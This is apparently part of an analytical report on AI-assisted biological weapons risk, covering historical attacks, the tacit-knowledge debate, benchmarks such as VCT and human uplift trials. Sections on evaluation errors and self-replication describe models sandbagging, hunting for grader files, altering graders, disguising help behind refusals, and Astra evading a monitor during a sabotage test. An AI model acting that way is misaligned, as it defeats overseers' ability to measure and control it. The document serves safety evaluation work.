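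Even after making sarin, Aum Shinrikyo bungled the delivery. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says Aum never worked out where and how to release it. The article estimates that the release Aum originally planned could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Better planning might have made the attack deadlier, but most tests of AI models concern laboratory work rather than planning.

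Aum also kept trying. It failed with one agent, moved to another, went back to the first, and pursued chemicals alongside both.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters went out in September and October 2001. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one of the contaminated mail-sorting centres stayed closed until 2005.

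The Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army research institute, had carried out the 2001 anthrax mailings alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care and found that he had worked unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee later reviewed the laboratory evidence but took no position on his guilt. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises the committee's finding that the genetic similarities between the mailed spores and those in the flask were consistent with the official account but did not rule out other sources.

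If the official account is right, Ivins faced almost none of the obstacles that stopped Aum. He had access to a dangerous strain because his job was to look after it, and he had long practice and a proper laboratory. He recruited nobody and used the postal service for delivery. A chatbot could have added very little. Police had disrupted Aum almost by accident, but investigators needed seven years and more than 10,000 interviews to reach a conclusion about Ivins.

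Motive is the limiting factor in this case. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This fact can support opposite conclusions about AI. Ability alone evidently produces few attackers, which is reassuring, but giving the skill to many more people could also equip more of the few who have the motive. Suppose one person in ten million would use disease to kill on a large scale if they could, and a million people have the skill. The expected number of people with both the motive and the skill is 0.1. If a model gave the skill to a hundred million people, the expected number would be 10.

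That calculation assumes that murderous intent is as common among people who have newly gained the capability as among trained biologists. It could be more common, because years of supervised study probably filter out some unstable people, or less common, because somebody determined to use disease as a weapon might already have enrolled in a biology degree. Neither the two historical cases nor any test of a model can settle this.

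### Teams and management in state programmes

Governments have had far more money and talent than Aum, but most of their biological weapons programmes also disappointed them. To find out why, the weapons proliferation researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. She concluded in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that success depended on how managers organised the work and whether people could pass on what they had learned, as well as on gathering information and experts.

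She gave examples in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at a new Soviet laboratory in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with instructors from an older weapons laboratory. American scientists, who began without instructors, told her they needed about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough.

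Secrecy makes this worse, because the measures that hide a programme also stop its staff from sharing knowledge. Managers divide the staff so that no one can betray much, so a scientist with a problem can't find the colleague who has already solved it. Managers also promote people they trust over people who know the subject, as when the South African programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

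This evidence is better than anything available on terrorist groups, but it has limits. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), by Eden, Egert and colleagues, is a set of scholarly reviews of Ouagrham-Gormley's later book. In it, Lynn Eden recounts how rigid planning and faked results hampered the Soviet programme. The programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax, according to a defector, so bad management slowed a rich and determined state without stopping it. The American programme suffered from low priority as well as poor coordination, so its slow progress partly reflects a lack of interest in the weapons.

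States also had different aims from terrorist groups. An army wants large stocks that keep in storage and work predictably, while a terrorist group might settle for much less. So five or twenty years may overstate the time such a group needs, although it would lack experienced instructors and comparable laboratories.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

These histories support a sceptical argument about AI. Aum and several governments had money and access to scientific literature, and usually failed anyway. They lacked tacit knowledge and an organisation that could build it up. A language model supplies information in words, which attackers seldom lacked, so on this argument it would help them little.

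Ouagrham-Gormley illustrated the difficulty with a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique. He mastered it there but could not make it work after he returned home, and his colleagues suspected a difference in the water. She also asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said at first that it would be easy, but as she had him go through the stages one by one, he kept thinking of things they would have to know.

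She also objects that people who need a chatbot's help can't tell when its advice is bad, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An expert would catch the error but needs the help less.

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, published a reply titled *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers both skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise the common ways it goes wrong. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and only learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes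 takes years.

They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for beginners, but maintain that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, somebody could cause great harm without the expertise that state programmes spent years acquiring, and the record of those programmes is a poor guide to the danger. The choice of agents is another reason the historical cases may be a poor guide. Neither anthrax nor botulism normally spreads from person to person, so Aum needed large quantities and working sprayers, and somebody using a contagious disease might not.

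Jia and colleagues also show that the basic skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, including school pupils, enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training material is easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

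All of this depends on the claim about the simplest route, which outsiders can't check because publishing the details would help attackers. The figures on students are weaker support than they look, because most of those students learned from teachers in equipped laboratories, with harmless organisms and no reason to hide. Aum is also an awkward case for SecureBio. A beginner should learn to spot contamination, a common failure, within months, yet for years it troubled a programme run by a trained virologist. Either Aum was unusually inept, or routine skills are harder to acquire in secret than in a classroom.

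Both arguments are also compatible with a small uplift. If basic skills are easy to learn, the danger is greater than sceptics believe, but people can learn them without a model. If they are hard to learn, the danger today is lower, but a model that coaches people patiently might make more difference. Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI to a later article. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could replace a trained person in judging whether cells look healthy, a prediction that researchers can test.

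Specialists with access to secret information could resolve part of the disagreement by listing what the simplest route requires and placing each skill on SecureBio's scale. Wet-lab trials could address another part if beginners worked unsupervised for months and the trials recorded where they failed. SecureBio would be largely right if most failures came from poor technique and disappeared with practice, while the sceptics would be largely right if practised beginners still got stuck on problems they couldn't diagnose. Adding a second group with access to a model would show whether the model could diagnose those problems for them. No such trial would reproduce the secrecy and distrust that badly damaged Aum and the state programmes.

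### Attempts with a chatbot's help

Investigators have documented AI-run intrusions into computer networks, but physical attacks with a chatbot's help have been fewer and cruder. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The city's police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers contained warnings and information already public on the internet. That May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of sending him chemicals, which a chatbot can't supply.

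A North Carolina man has sued OpenAI over an alleged poisoning, claiming that its chatbot gave his wife information about a poisonous plant and how to conceal it (NDTV, *US Man Sues OpenAI, Claims ChatGPT Helped Estranged Wife Plan His Murder*). Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case the following April for lack of evidence. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police. No court has established that a poisoning took place.

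The husband also alleges that ChatGPT increased his wife's mistrust of him over months of conversation. If that is true, the chatbot affected her motive as well as her knowledge, and uplift trials don't measure effects on motive.

The cases closest to biological weapons come from Anthropic. In September 2026, it disclosed that it had disrupted five possible instances of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of such weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" were evading its access controls, but admitted that their intentions were hard to judge. It did not claim that Claude had brought an attack closer. The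 disclosure is good evidence that such people want to use Claude, but only weak evidence about how much it helped them.

Earlier cases suggest that many of these events would have happened without a chatbot. In 2018 a Navy veteran in Utah mailed letters containing castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, to President Trump and other leaders, according to ABC News' *Man charged after toxic letters sent to Trump, other leaders*. In 2020 a woman made ricin at her home in Quebec and mailed it to Trump and eight Texas officials, according to The BayNet's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty To Mailing Ricin To President Trump In 2020*. ChatGPT did not exist yet. If either person had done the same thing in 2026 and left a record of chatbot conversations, many people would have blamed the chatbot.

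K99.1 FM's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) covers a ricin indictment and mentions no chatbot, but that doesn't rule out the accused having used one.

A record of an attacker's conversation with a chatbot doesn't show whether the attacker needed the answer. If half of all adults use chatbots for everyday questions, roughly half of all attackers will probably have consulted one about something, even if chatbots never change the outcome of an attack. The number of such cases will therefore grow as chatbots spread, whether or not attacks become more frequent.

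A trial can help with the average case. If a fraction $p_0$ of attempts succeed without the model and $p_1$ succeed with it, the share of assisted successes that needed the model is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{1}{U}$$

where $U$ is the uplift ratio. An uplift of 1.3 gives 23% and an uplift of 5 gives 80%. (If the model's bad advice also ruins some attempts that would have succeeded, the true share is higher.) The formula can't identify which successes they were. For a single case, an investigator would need evidence that the attacker had been stuck and had failed to find the answer elsewhere, and got past the problem only after the model supplied it. The public accounts of these cases contain nothing of that kind.

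### How little an absence of attacks proves

No known biological attack with AI help has caused mass casualties. To see how much comfort this offers, suppose that attacks happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which a quiet period that long would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

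| Years without an attack | Highest rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 3 | One a year |
| 10 | One every 3 years or so |
| 25 | One every 8 years or so |
| 300 | One a century |

Three years without an attack are compatible with an average rate of one attack a year. It would take about 300 years without an attack to put an upper bound of one a century on the rate, and even that rate would be terrible if each attack killed millions.

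The relevant period is also shorter than the time chatbots have existed. Counted from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, it is about a year and a half, which is too short to rule out a rate of two attacks a year. The period also restarts with each much more capable model. The record since May 2025 reflects what attackers could do with the safeguards in place, so it doesn't show what would happen without them.

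Longer periods without an attack are better evidence of how often attacks occur. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack by terrorists with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years then passed without such an attack using a biological weapon. If the true rate had been one every five years, the probability of a gap that long would have been below 1%, so the record refutes the more alarming forecasts. At a rate of one every ten years, the probability would have been 8%, so the gap would have been unlikely but far from impossible.

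A short period without serious attempts is even weaker evidence of whether AI has changed their rate. Suppose that such attempts used to come once every 20 years on average, and that an analyst gives even odds that AI has tripled this rate. The chance of three years without an attempt is 86% at the old rate and 64% at the tripled rate. After three such years, the analyst should lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 43%.

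All these figures assume that somebody would notice every attack. Aum sprayed its material in Tokyo in 1993, and neighbours complained of the smell. Police collected samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack two years later. An analyst counting biological attacks at the end of 1993 would have missed all of the cult's. If observers notice only half of all attempts, the upper bound on the rate doubles to $6/T$.

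Danzig compared the threat from such cults to Russian roulette, in which many harmless chambers are little evidence about the next one. Failed attempts are more useful evidence than the absence of catastrophes, because they are more common than catastrophes and because, as Bleek argues from Aum's history, a failed attempt may be a rehearsal for a later attack. A consistent count of attempts could reveal a doubling within a few years. But AI companies now monitor conversations that nobody could have seen before, so a rising count may partly reflect better detection.

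## Tests of the model on its own

Counting real attempts takes years, but developers must judge a new model quickly. SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests without human participants, in which the model answers questions or does a task on a computer. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for every model.

A question set tests whether a model could give the advice somebody would need at a particular step. If beginners' experiments tend to fail for reasons that no manual covers, questions about failed experiments test whether a model could advise them. The score is evidence about the risk only if the questions resemble the problems that would stop an attacker, and the attacker could describe those problems to the model and act on its answers.

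An agent task simulates a step that is done on a computer. The model gets software tools and has to deliver a finished product. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks, which correspond to successive steps of a possible pathway: designing DNA fragments that a supplier could make, getting them past the supplier's safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot to join them. Because the model does the work itself, evaluators don't have to assume that a person could follow its advice.

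These tasks still end with a computer file. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the first two for Beam, a model with published weights. Beam produced acceptable fragment designs in 23 of 28 scored attempts. On the screening task it averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% counting only the best of three tries at each sequence. Nobody ordered any DNA, and each task used only ten sequences. To match the higher figure, an attacker would also have to recognise the best try, which the graders did in the test.

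### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

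The test therefore covers tacit knowledge that people can put into words, such as what a senior colleague might say about a picture of unhealthy cells, but not manual skill.

For comparison, virologists answered questions in the areas they considered their strongest, and averaged only 22.1%. The scoring partly explains this low figure. In the usual format, a question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no others. Somebody who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right with probability

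$$0.8^7 = 0.21$$

and somebody who is right 92.5% of the time does so with probability

$$0.925^7 = 0.58$$

Scores of 21% and 58% can therefore reflect a much smaller gap in accuracy on single judgements. Comparing the scores is closer to laboratory work if one misjudgement ruins an experiment, and comparing accuracy on single judgements is closer if it doesn't.

The answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio believes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it because they have learned from the writings of many specialists.

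| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | Original test, own specialities | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Original test | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 before release, April 2026 | Original test | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra before release, September 2026 | Original test | 57.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra before release, September 2026 | Second version | 57.7% |
| Virologists | Second version, text only | 21.1% |
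| GLM-5.2, November 2026 | Second version, text only | 56.4% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's scores are the highest SecureBio has observed, although they exclude questions the model refused to answer. GLM-5.2's score, in the last row, may matter more for misuse because the model's weights are published. It is not strictly comparable with Astra's, because Reflection AI used only the 107 questions without images out of the 279 in the test's second version.

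Two other question sets appear often in developers' reports. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology. Epoch AI compares many of them to a science quiz, possibly because the designers mainly wanted a tool for research on removing such knowledge from models. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general laboratory research. In one part, the model has to find an error that the designers planted in a published procedure, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

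In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on VCT's text questions more than quadrupled over that period. According to Justen's summary of the study, the best score on LAB-Bench's planted-error questions more than doubled.

### What outsiders could judge

In June 2025 Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight developers. It considered VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because VCT tests practical knowledge that would matter for producing a dangerous virus. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

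Epoch could say little about most of the other tests, because developers had published too few details of the tasks or the grading. It accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous information from attackers, but the reports also omitted harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores and whether the testers had tried hard enough to elicit the model's full ability. Outsiders therefore had to trust the results, even though developers have a motive to test weakly, since a high score can oblige them to add costly safeguards. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently not disclosed whether they ran biological tests.

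*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a 23-item checklist for describing such tests. Sixteen of the items were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, but most descriptions of a single test met far fewer. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for the test with planted errors and 8 of 22 for another test. Developers can't justify all the gaps by the need for secrecy, because at least one of them had reported most of the items.

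Comparing models has become easier since then. SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies, all tested with identical settings. Reflection AI ran its biological tests on 13 models with published weights, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also listed what each test's result doesn't establish. Outsiders can test models with published weights themselves, whatever the developer chooses to report.

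Some people object that the real bottleneck is physical. Epoch identified two versions of this objection: attackers lack manual skill, and they lack a well-equipped laboratory that they can use without attracting attention. A question set tests neither manual skill nor access to a laboratory, so even a perfect score should not persuade these sceptics. Epoch thought they somewhat overstated the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. It also noted that many people already have access to laboratories. But it agreed that a full answer would require trials with physical work.

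In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues had made a broader criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the published research, found much of it speculative or poorly documented, and concluded that it did not support popular fears. They argued that models seemed to add little to what people could find on the internet, and that getting information is only an early step in a long pathway. No study had connected better information with success at the later steps. They asked researchers to analyse the whole pathway and pay more attention to AI tools built for biology.

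The argument about the internet has weakened the most. It relied on trials in which people planned attacks with models of GPT-4's generation or earlier. VCT consists of questions that non-experts could not answer by searching the web, and models now do much better on them than specialists. People may still fail to use the information a model can give them, and only trials with people can test that. No test of a model alone has answered the argument about the rest of the pathway.

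Developers and testers have begun to evaluate models on biological design, with mixed results. In one OpenAI test, models predict how well variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the laboratory measurements, against 0.29 for a simple method based on a specialised protein model. But when Astra designed DNA sequences to bind particular proteins, it beat a freely available design program only 11% of the time. This result supports Peppin and colleagues' emphasis on specialised tools, though general models are also becoming able to build and operate such tools. A version of Astra that rarely refuses requests reproduced biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their reported performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's previous model.

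### Errors that lower a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue for reading the full record of what a model did in a test instead of relying on the final score. Their examples come mostly from software, customer service and computer security, but agent tasks in biology use similar tools and graders. In a test of airline customer service, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what the models could do reliably. In other tests, errors in using the tools accounted for half or more of the failures. A scoring bug in one set of tasks had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16%.

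Limits on computing power can have the same effect. In one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents working on cybersecurity tasks kept improving as testers let them read and write ten or a hundred times as much text. A low score may therefore reflect the testers' budget, and a well-funded attacker could spend more.

Counting refusals as failures understates a model's ability, but leaving them out can overstate it if the model tends to answer the easier questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens, so its high score on the rest may be a poor guide to its ability on the whole set. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 said it was refusing in every run of one protein-design task, but then often described an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. A grader who looked only for a refusal would have recorded those runs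 as safe, even though the user had received much of the help they asked for.

Testers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues quote one test in which o3 concluded, in its written reasoning, that good results in physics would bring a penalty and that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered doing badly but answered honestly. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch it. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it is inclined to sandbag. But a low score is now less reassuring, because testers can no longer assume that a model's written reasoning would reveal sandbagging.

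A model that sandbags only when it matters has to recognise that it is being tested. Models already look for signs of a test. Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, and several other models speculated about how the grader worked. None found anything useful, and the models that searched most did not consistently score highest. A model that recognises a test can also raise its score by tailoring its answer to the grader. On the screening task, Beam assumed that nobody would check whether its fragments could be put back together, and mostly lost marks for it.

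### Errors that raise a score

A leaked answer is the most direct cause of an inflated score. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the solutions to hacking exercises in online blogs, and others that retrieved the corrected program from its version history. Some agents altered the code that graded them.

A leak can be as small as the name of a setting. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to predict which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. It wasn't supposed to know that exactly one was correct, but some early versions of Astra inferred this from a setting whose name included the words "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. The released model scored zero on it, although anyone who knew that only one protein was correct could have scored about 20% by guessing. The zero may partly reflect how Astra handled an unusual question format. If so, the test could have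 understated the model's ability as well as overstated it.

Models can also reproduce answers from their training data. In a test that requires working attacks on known software flaws, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI thinks Astra's overall score of 100% may be inflated. It then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, so memorization did not explain the whole improvement.

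Even an accurate score can mislead if the task leaves out difficulties of real work. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the people who maintain the software in a popular programming test would reject half of the solutions that pass it. In VCT, the question's author has already noticed that something is wrong and picked out the relevant details, both of which a beginner would have to do. SecureBio replies that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert help becomes necessary.

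Reflection AI's results suggest that the gap between what a model knows and what beginners can do with its help can be large. Beam answered 61% of the questions on dangerous human pathogens correctly, and a score of 31% would beat the median expert. But in a small planning trial, nine of ten beginners who used Beam scored zero.

Errors can make a model's scores too low or too high, so it is unsafe to use the scores either to rule a risk out or to conclude that one exists. Nobody knows the size of these errors well enough to assume that they cancel out. Reading the records of the tests would catch many cases where a tool broke or the model cheated to get an answer, but it can't show whether a person would have coped with a messier version of the task.

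### A pathway tested in parts

Self-replication would be a pathway without a human attacker, in which a model copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control. The model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights and keep the copy running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on parts of this pathway. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but AISI still thought a model would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

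The two findings are compatible. Suppose that self-replication takes five steps and that a model passes each one 60% of the time. Its chance of passing all five is

$$0.6^5 = 0.08$$

If the model passed each step only 5% of the time, its chance of completing them all would be about 3 in 10 million. Raising the pass rate on each step twelvefold, to 60%, would make completion about 250,000 times more likely, though the model would still fail in more than nine attempts out of ten. With ten independent attempts, it would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody noticed the failures and stopped it.

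An average can also hide a step that the model cannot pass. A model that passes four steps 75% of the time and never passes the fifth has an average of 60% and no chance of replicating. The success rate on the hardest step, and how fast it is rising, would be more useful than the average.

OpenAI has since tested some related abilities in a more realistic setting. It built isolated copies of several of its internal services and instructed Astra to sabotage them secretly while doing ordinary programming work. The secret tasks included transferring protected weights and starting an unapproved version of a model. In one run, Astra followed step-by-step instructions and got a model running outside the monitoring system. A monitor that could see all of Astra's actions did not raise an alarm. Such evasion was rare when the monitor could see everything and OpenAI had set it to flag anything suspicious.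 The tests did not require Astra to earn money or survive on outside computers, so they cover only part of self-replication.

### When every model passes

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher calls many biological tests "pretty much saturated". A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish one model from another, or a safe model from a dangerous one, and this can happen even when scores are not near 100%. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested on the questions about human pathogens scored between 48% and 61%, well above the 31% that marks a good expert, so a rule that clears models scoring below the experts would have cleared none of them.

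Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it could get a beginner past an essential step, and that 95% of dangerous models pass a certain test. How useful the test is depends on how many harmless models also pass it.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

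The figure of 21% comes from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 0.21$$

As long as few harmless models pass the test, a failure nearly rules out danger and a pass is a serious warning. Once most harmless models pass, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. The test then can't support either the developer's claim that the model is safe or a critic's claim that it is dangerous, so both have to use other evidence to argue about the original 20%.

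Many harmless models will probably pass these tests, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. This also explains why Epoch finds low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous.

OpenAI is considering retiring a set of 156 questions about unpublished laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48% on the set, or 63% excluding refusals, and OpenAI treats 36% as the level of a strong expert. Retiring a saturated test loses little information about ability, but this one could still be worth running occasionally, because an unexplained fall in the score might be a sign of sandbagging.

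Harder questions would make it possible to rule out risks again, but someone has to write them and know the answers. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes the problem of measuring models that exceed all human experts when the existing tests are built from expert knowledge. SecureBio has already found questions on which several models consistently give answers that differ from VCT's answer key, and the models' answers may sometimes be right.

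Unpublished experiments avoid this problem because the laboratory result supplies the answer. OpenAI now uses them to test for the more advanced abilities that might help specialists design new threats. In three such tests, Astra had to predict how proteins or viruses would behave, and it scored below OpenAI's threshold each time. On the test about how viruses enter cells, it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. These results are some evidence that Astra would not help specialists in this way, though OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. The tests don't show whether Astra could help a beginner cause harm with a known disease.

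## Trials in which people plan and solve problems at a computer

To learn whether beginners can use the information a model provides, researchers have to give them the model and see what they do with it. In many trials, participants write a plan or solve problems at a computer, and the work stops before anyone handles physical materials. This keeps the trials safe and legal, but experts then have to judge from a document what would happen in the real world.

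### Two early trials without a significant difference

In 2023 the American research institute RAND ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 15 teams planned a biological attack over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. The main comparison used twelve teams of three. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot.

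Four biologists marked the biology of each plan from 1 to 9, and four security specialists marked its operations. RAND combined the two marks with a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is weak in one half. One team with a chatbot got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because it had built its operation on mistaken science. Its combined score was

$$\sqrt{4.50 \times 1.25} = 2.37$$

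where an ordinary average would have given 2.88.

Teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and teams without them averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of chatbots from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. This is good evidence against a large improvement in the marks, but an improvement of half a point would also fit the data.

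The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. RAND added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. A third added team, skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, came first with a score of 5.24. Its biology score came from careful reading of published research rather than from the chatbot. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly tested its safeguards rather than its full ability.

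OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours to do five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. These two gains are not comparable, because the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

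Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons, which guards against false alarms. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and the usual correction for 50 lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, the trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded one standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information, and noted that in this field a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

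Headlines about the two trials left out these qualifications. The titles of two forum posts, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, present a failure to detect a difference as a finding that there was none. The first post did note that RAND's method was sensitive to who was in each team. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the two results as conclusive.

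For such cases Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would matter, and report that a model makes no important difference only if the data rule out an uplift that large. RAND could have reported this if the threshold was one point on its nine-point scale, but not if it was half a point. Someone would still have to judge how much danger a point represents. Both trials used models from 2023, so we can learn little from them about current models, but later trials have had the same difficulties.

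### Novices with models against novices with the internet

A trial by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers had a much clearer result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices on eight sets of biology tasks, including SecureBio's virology questions and DNA design tasks. In one condition, novices could use only the internet, and in the other they could also use a choice of models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. Most questions had a 90-minute limit, and the longest task allowed 13 hours.

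Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level. From 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27%, and even the lower end is a substantial uplift.

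The gain was largest in a DNA design task, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. The average rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology questions and from 10.4% to 41.3% on questions about human pathogens. Both groups scored zero on the task of getting DNA past a supplier's screening.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. Experts scored 22.2% on the virology questions. On general laboratory methods, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model is as good as an expert under equal conditions. An expert with a model might score far higher than either group.

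The trial had 57 participants, but ten of them answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, switching between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. The results on virology and pathogens therefore depend on ten people. Most of those ten were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to think nobody cheated, but it also gave people without a model little reason to persist with questions they found hopeless. A determined attacker with only the internet might do better, which would make the true uplift smaller.

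Novices showed no uplift on the longest task, scoring 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The organisers had given everybody the research paper that the task depended on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of the models' value lay in finding the right source. If so, uplift would shrink for any attacker who already had the key document. However, only about 15 people did this task, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

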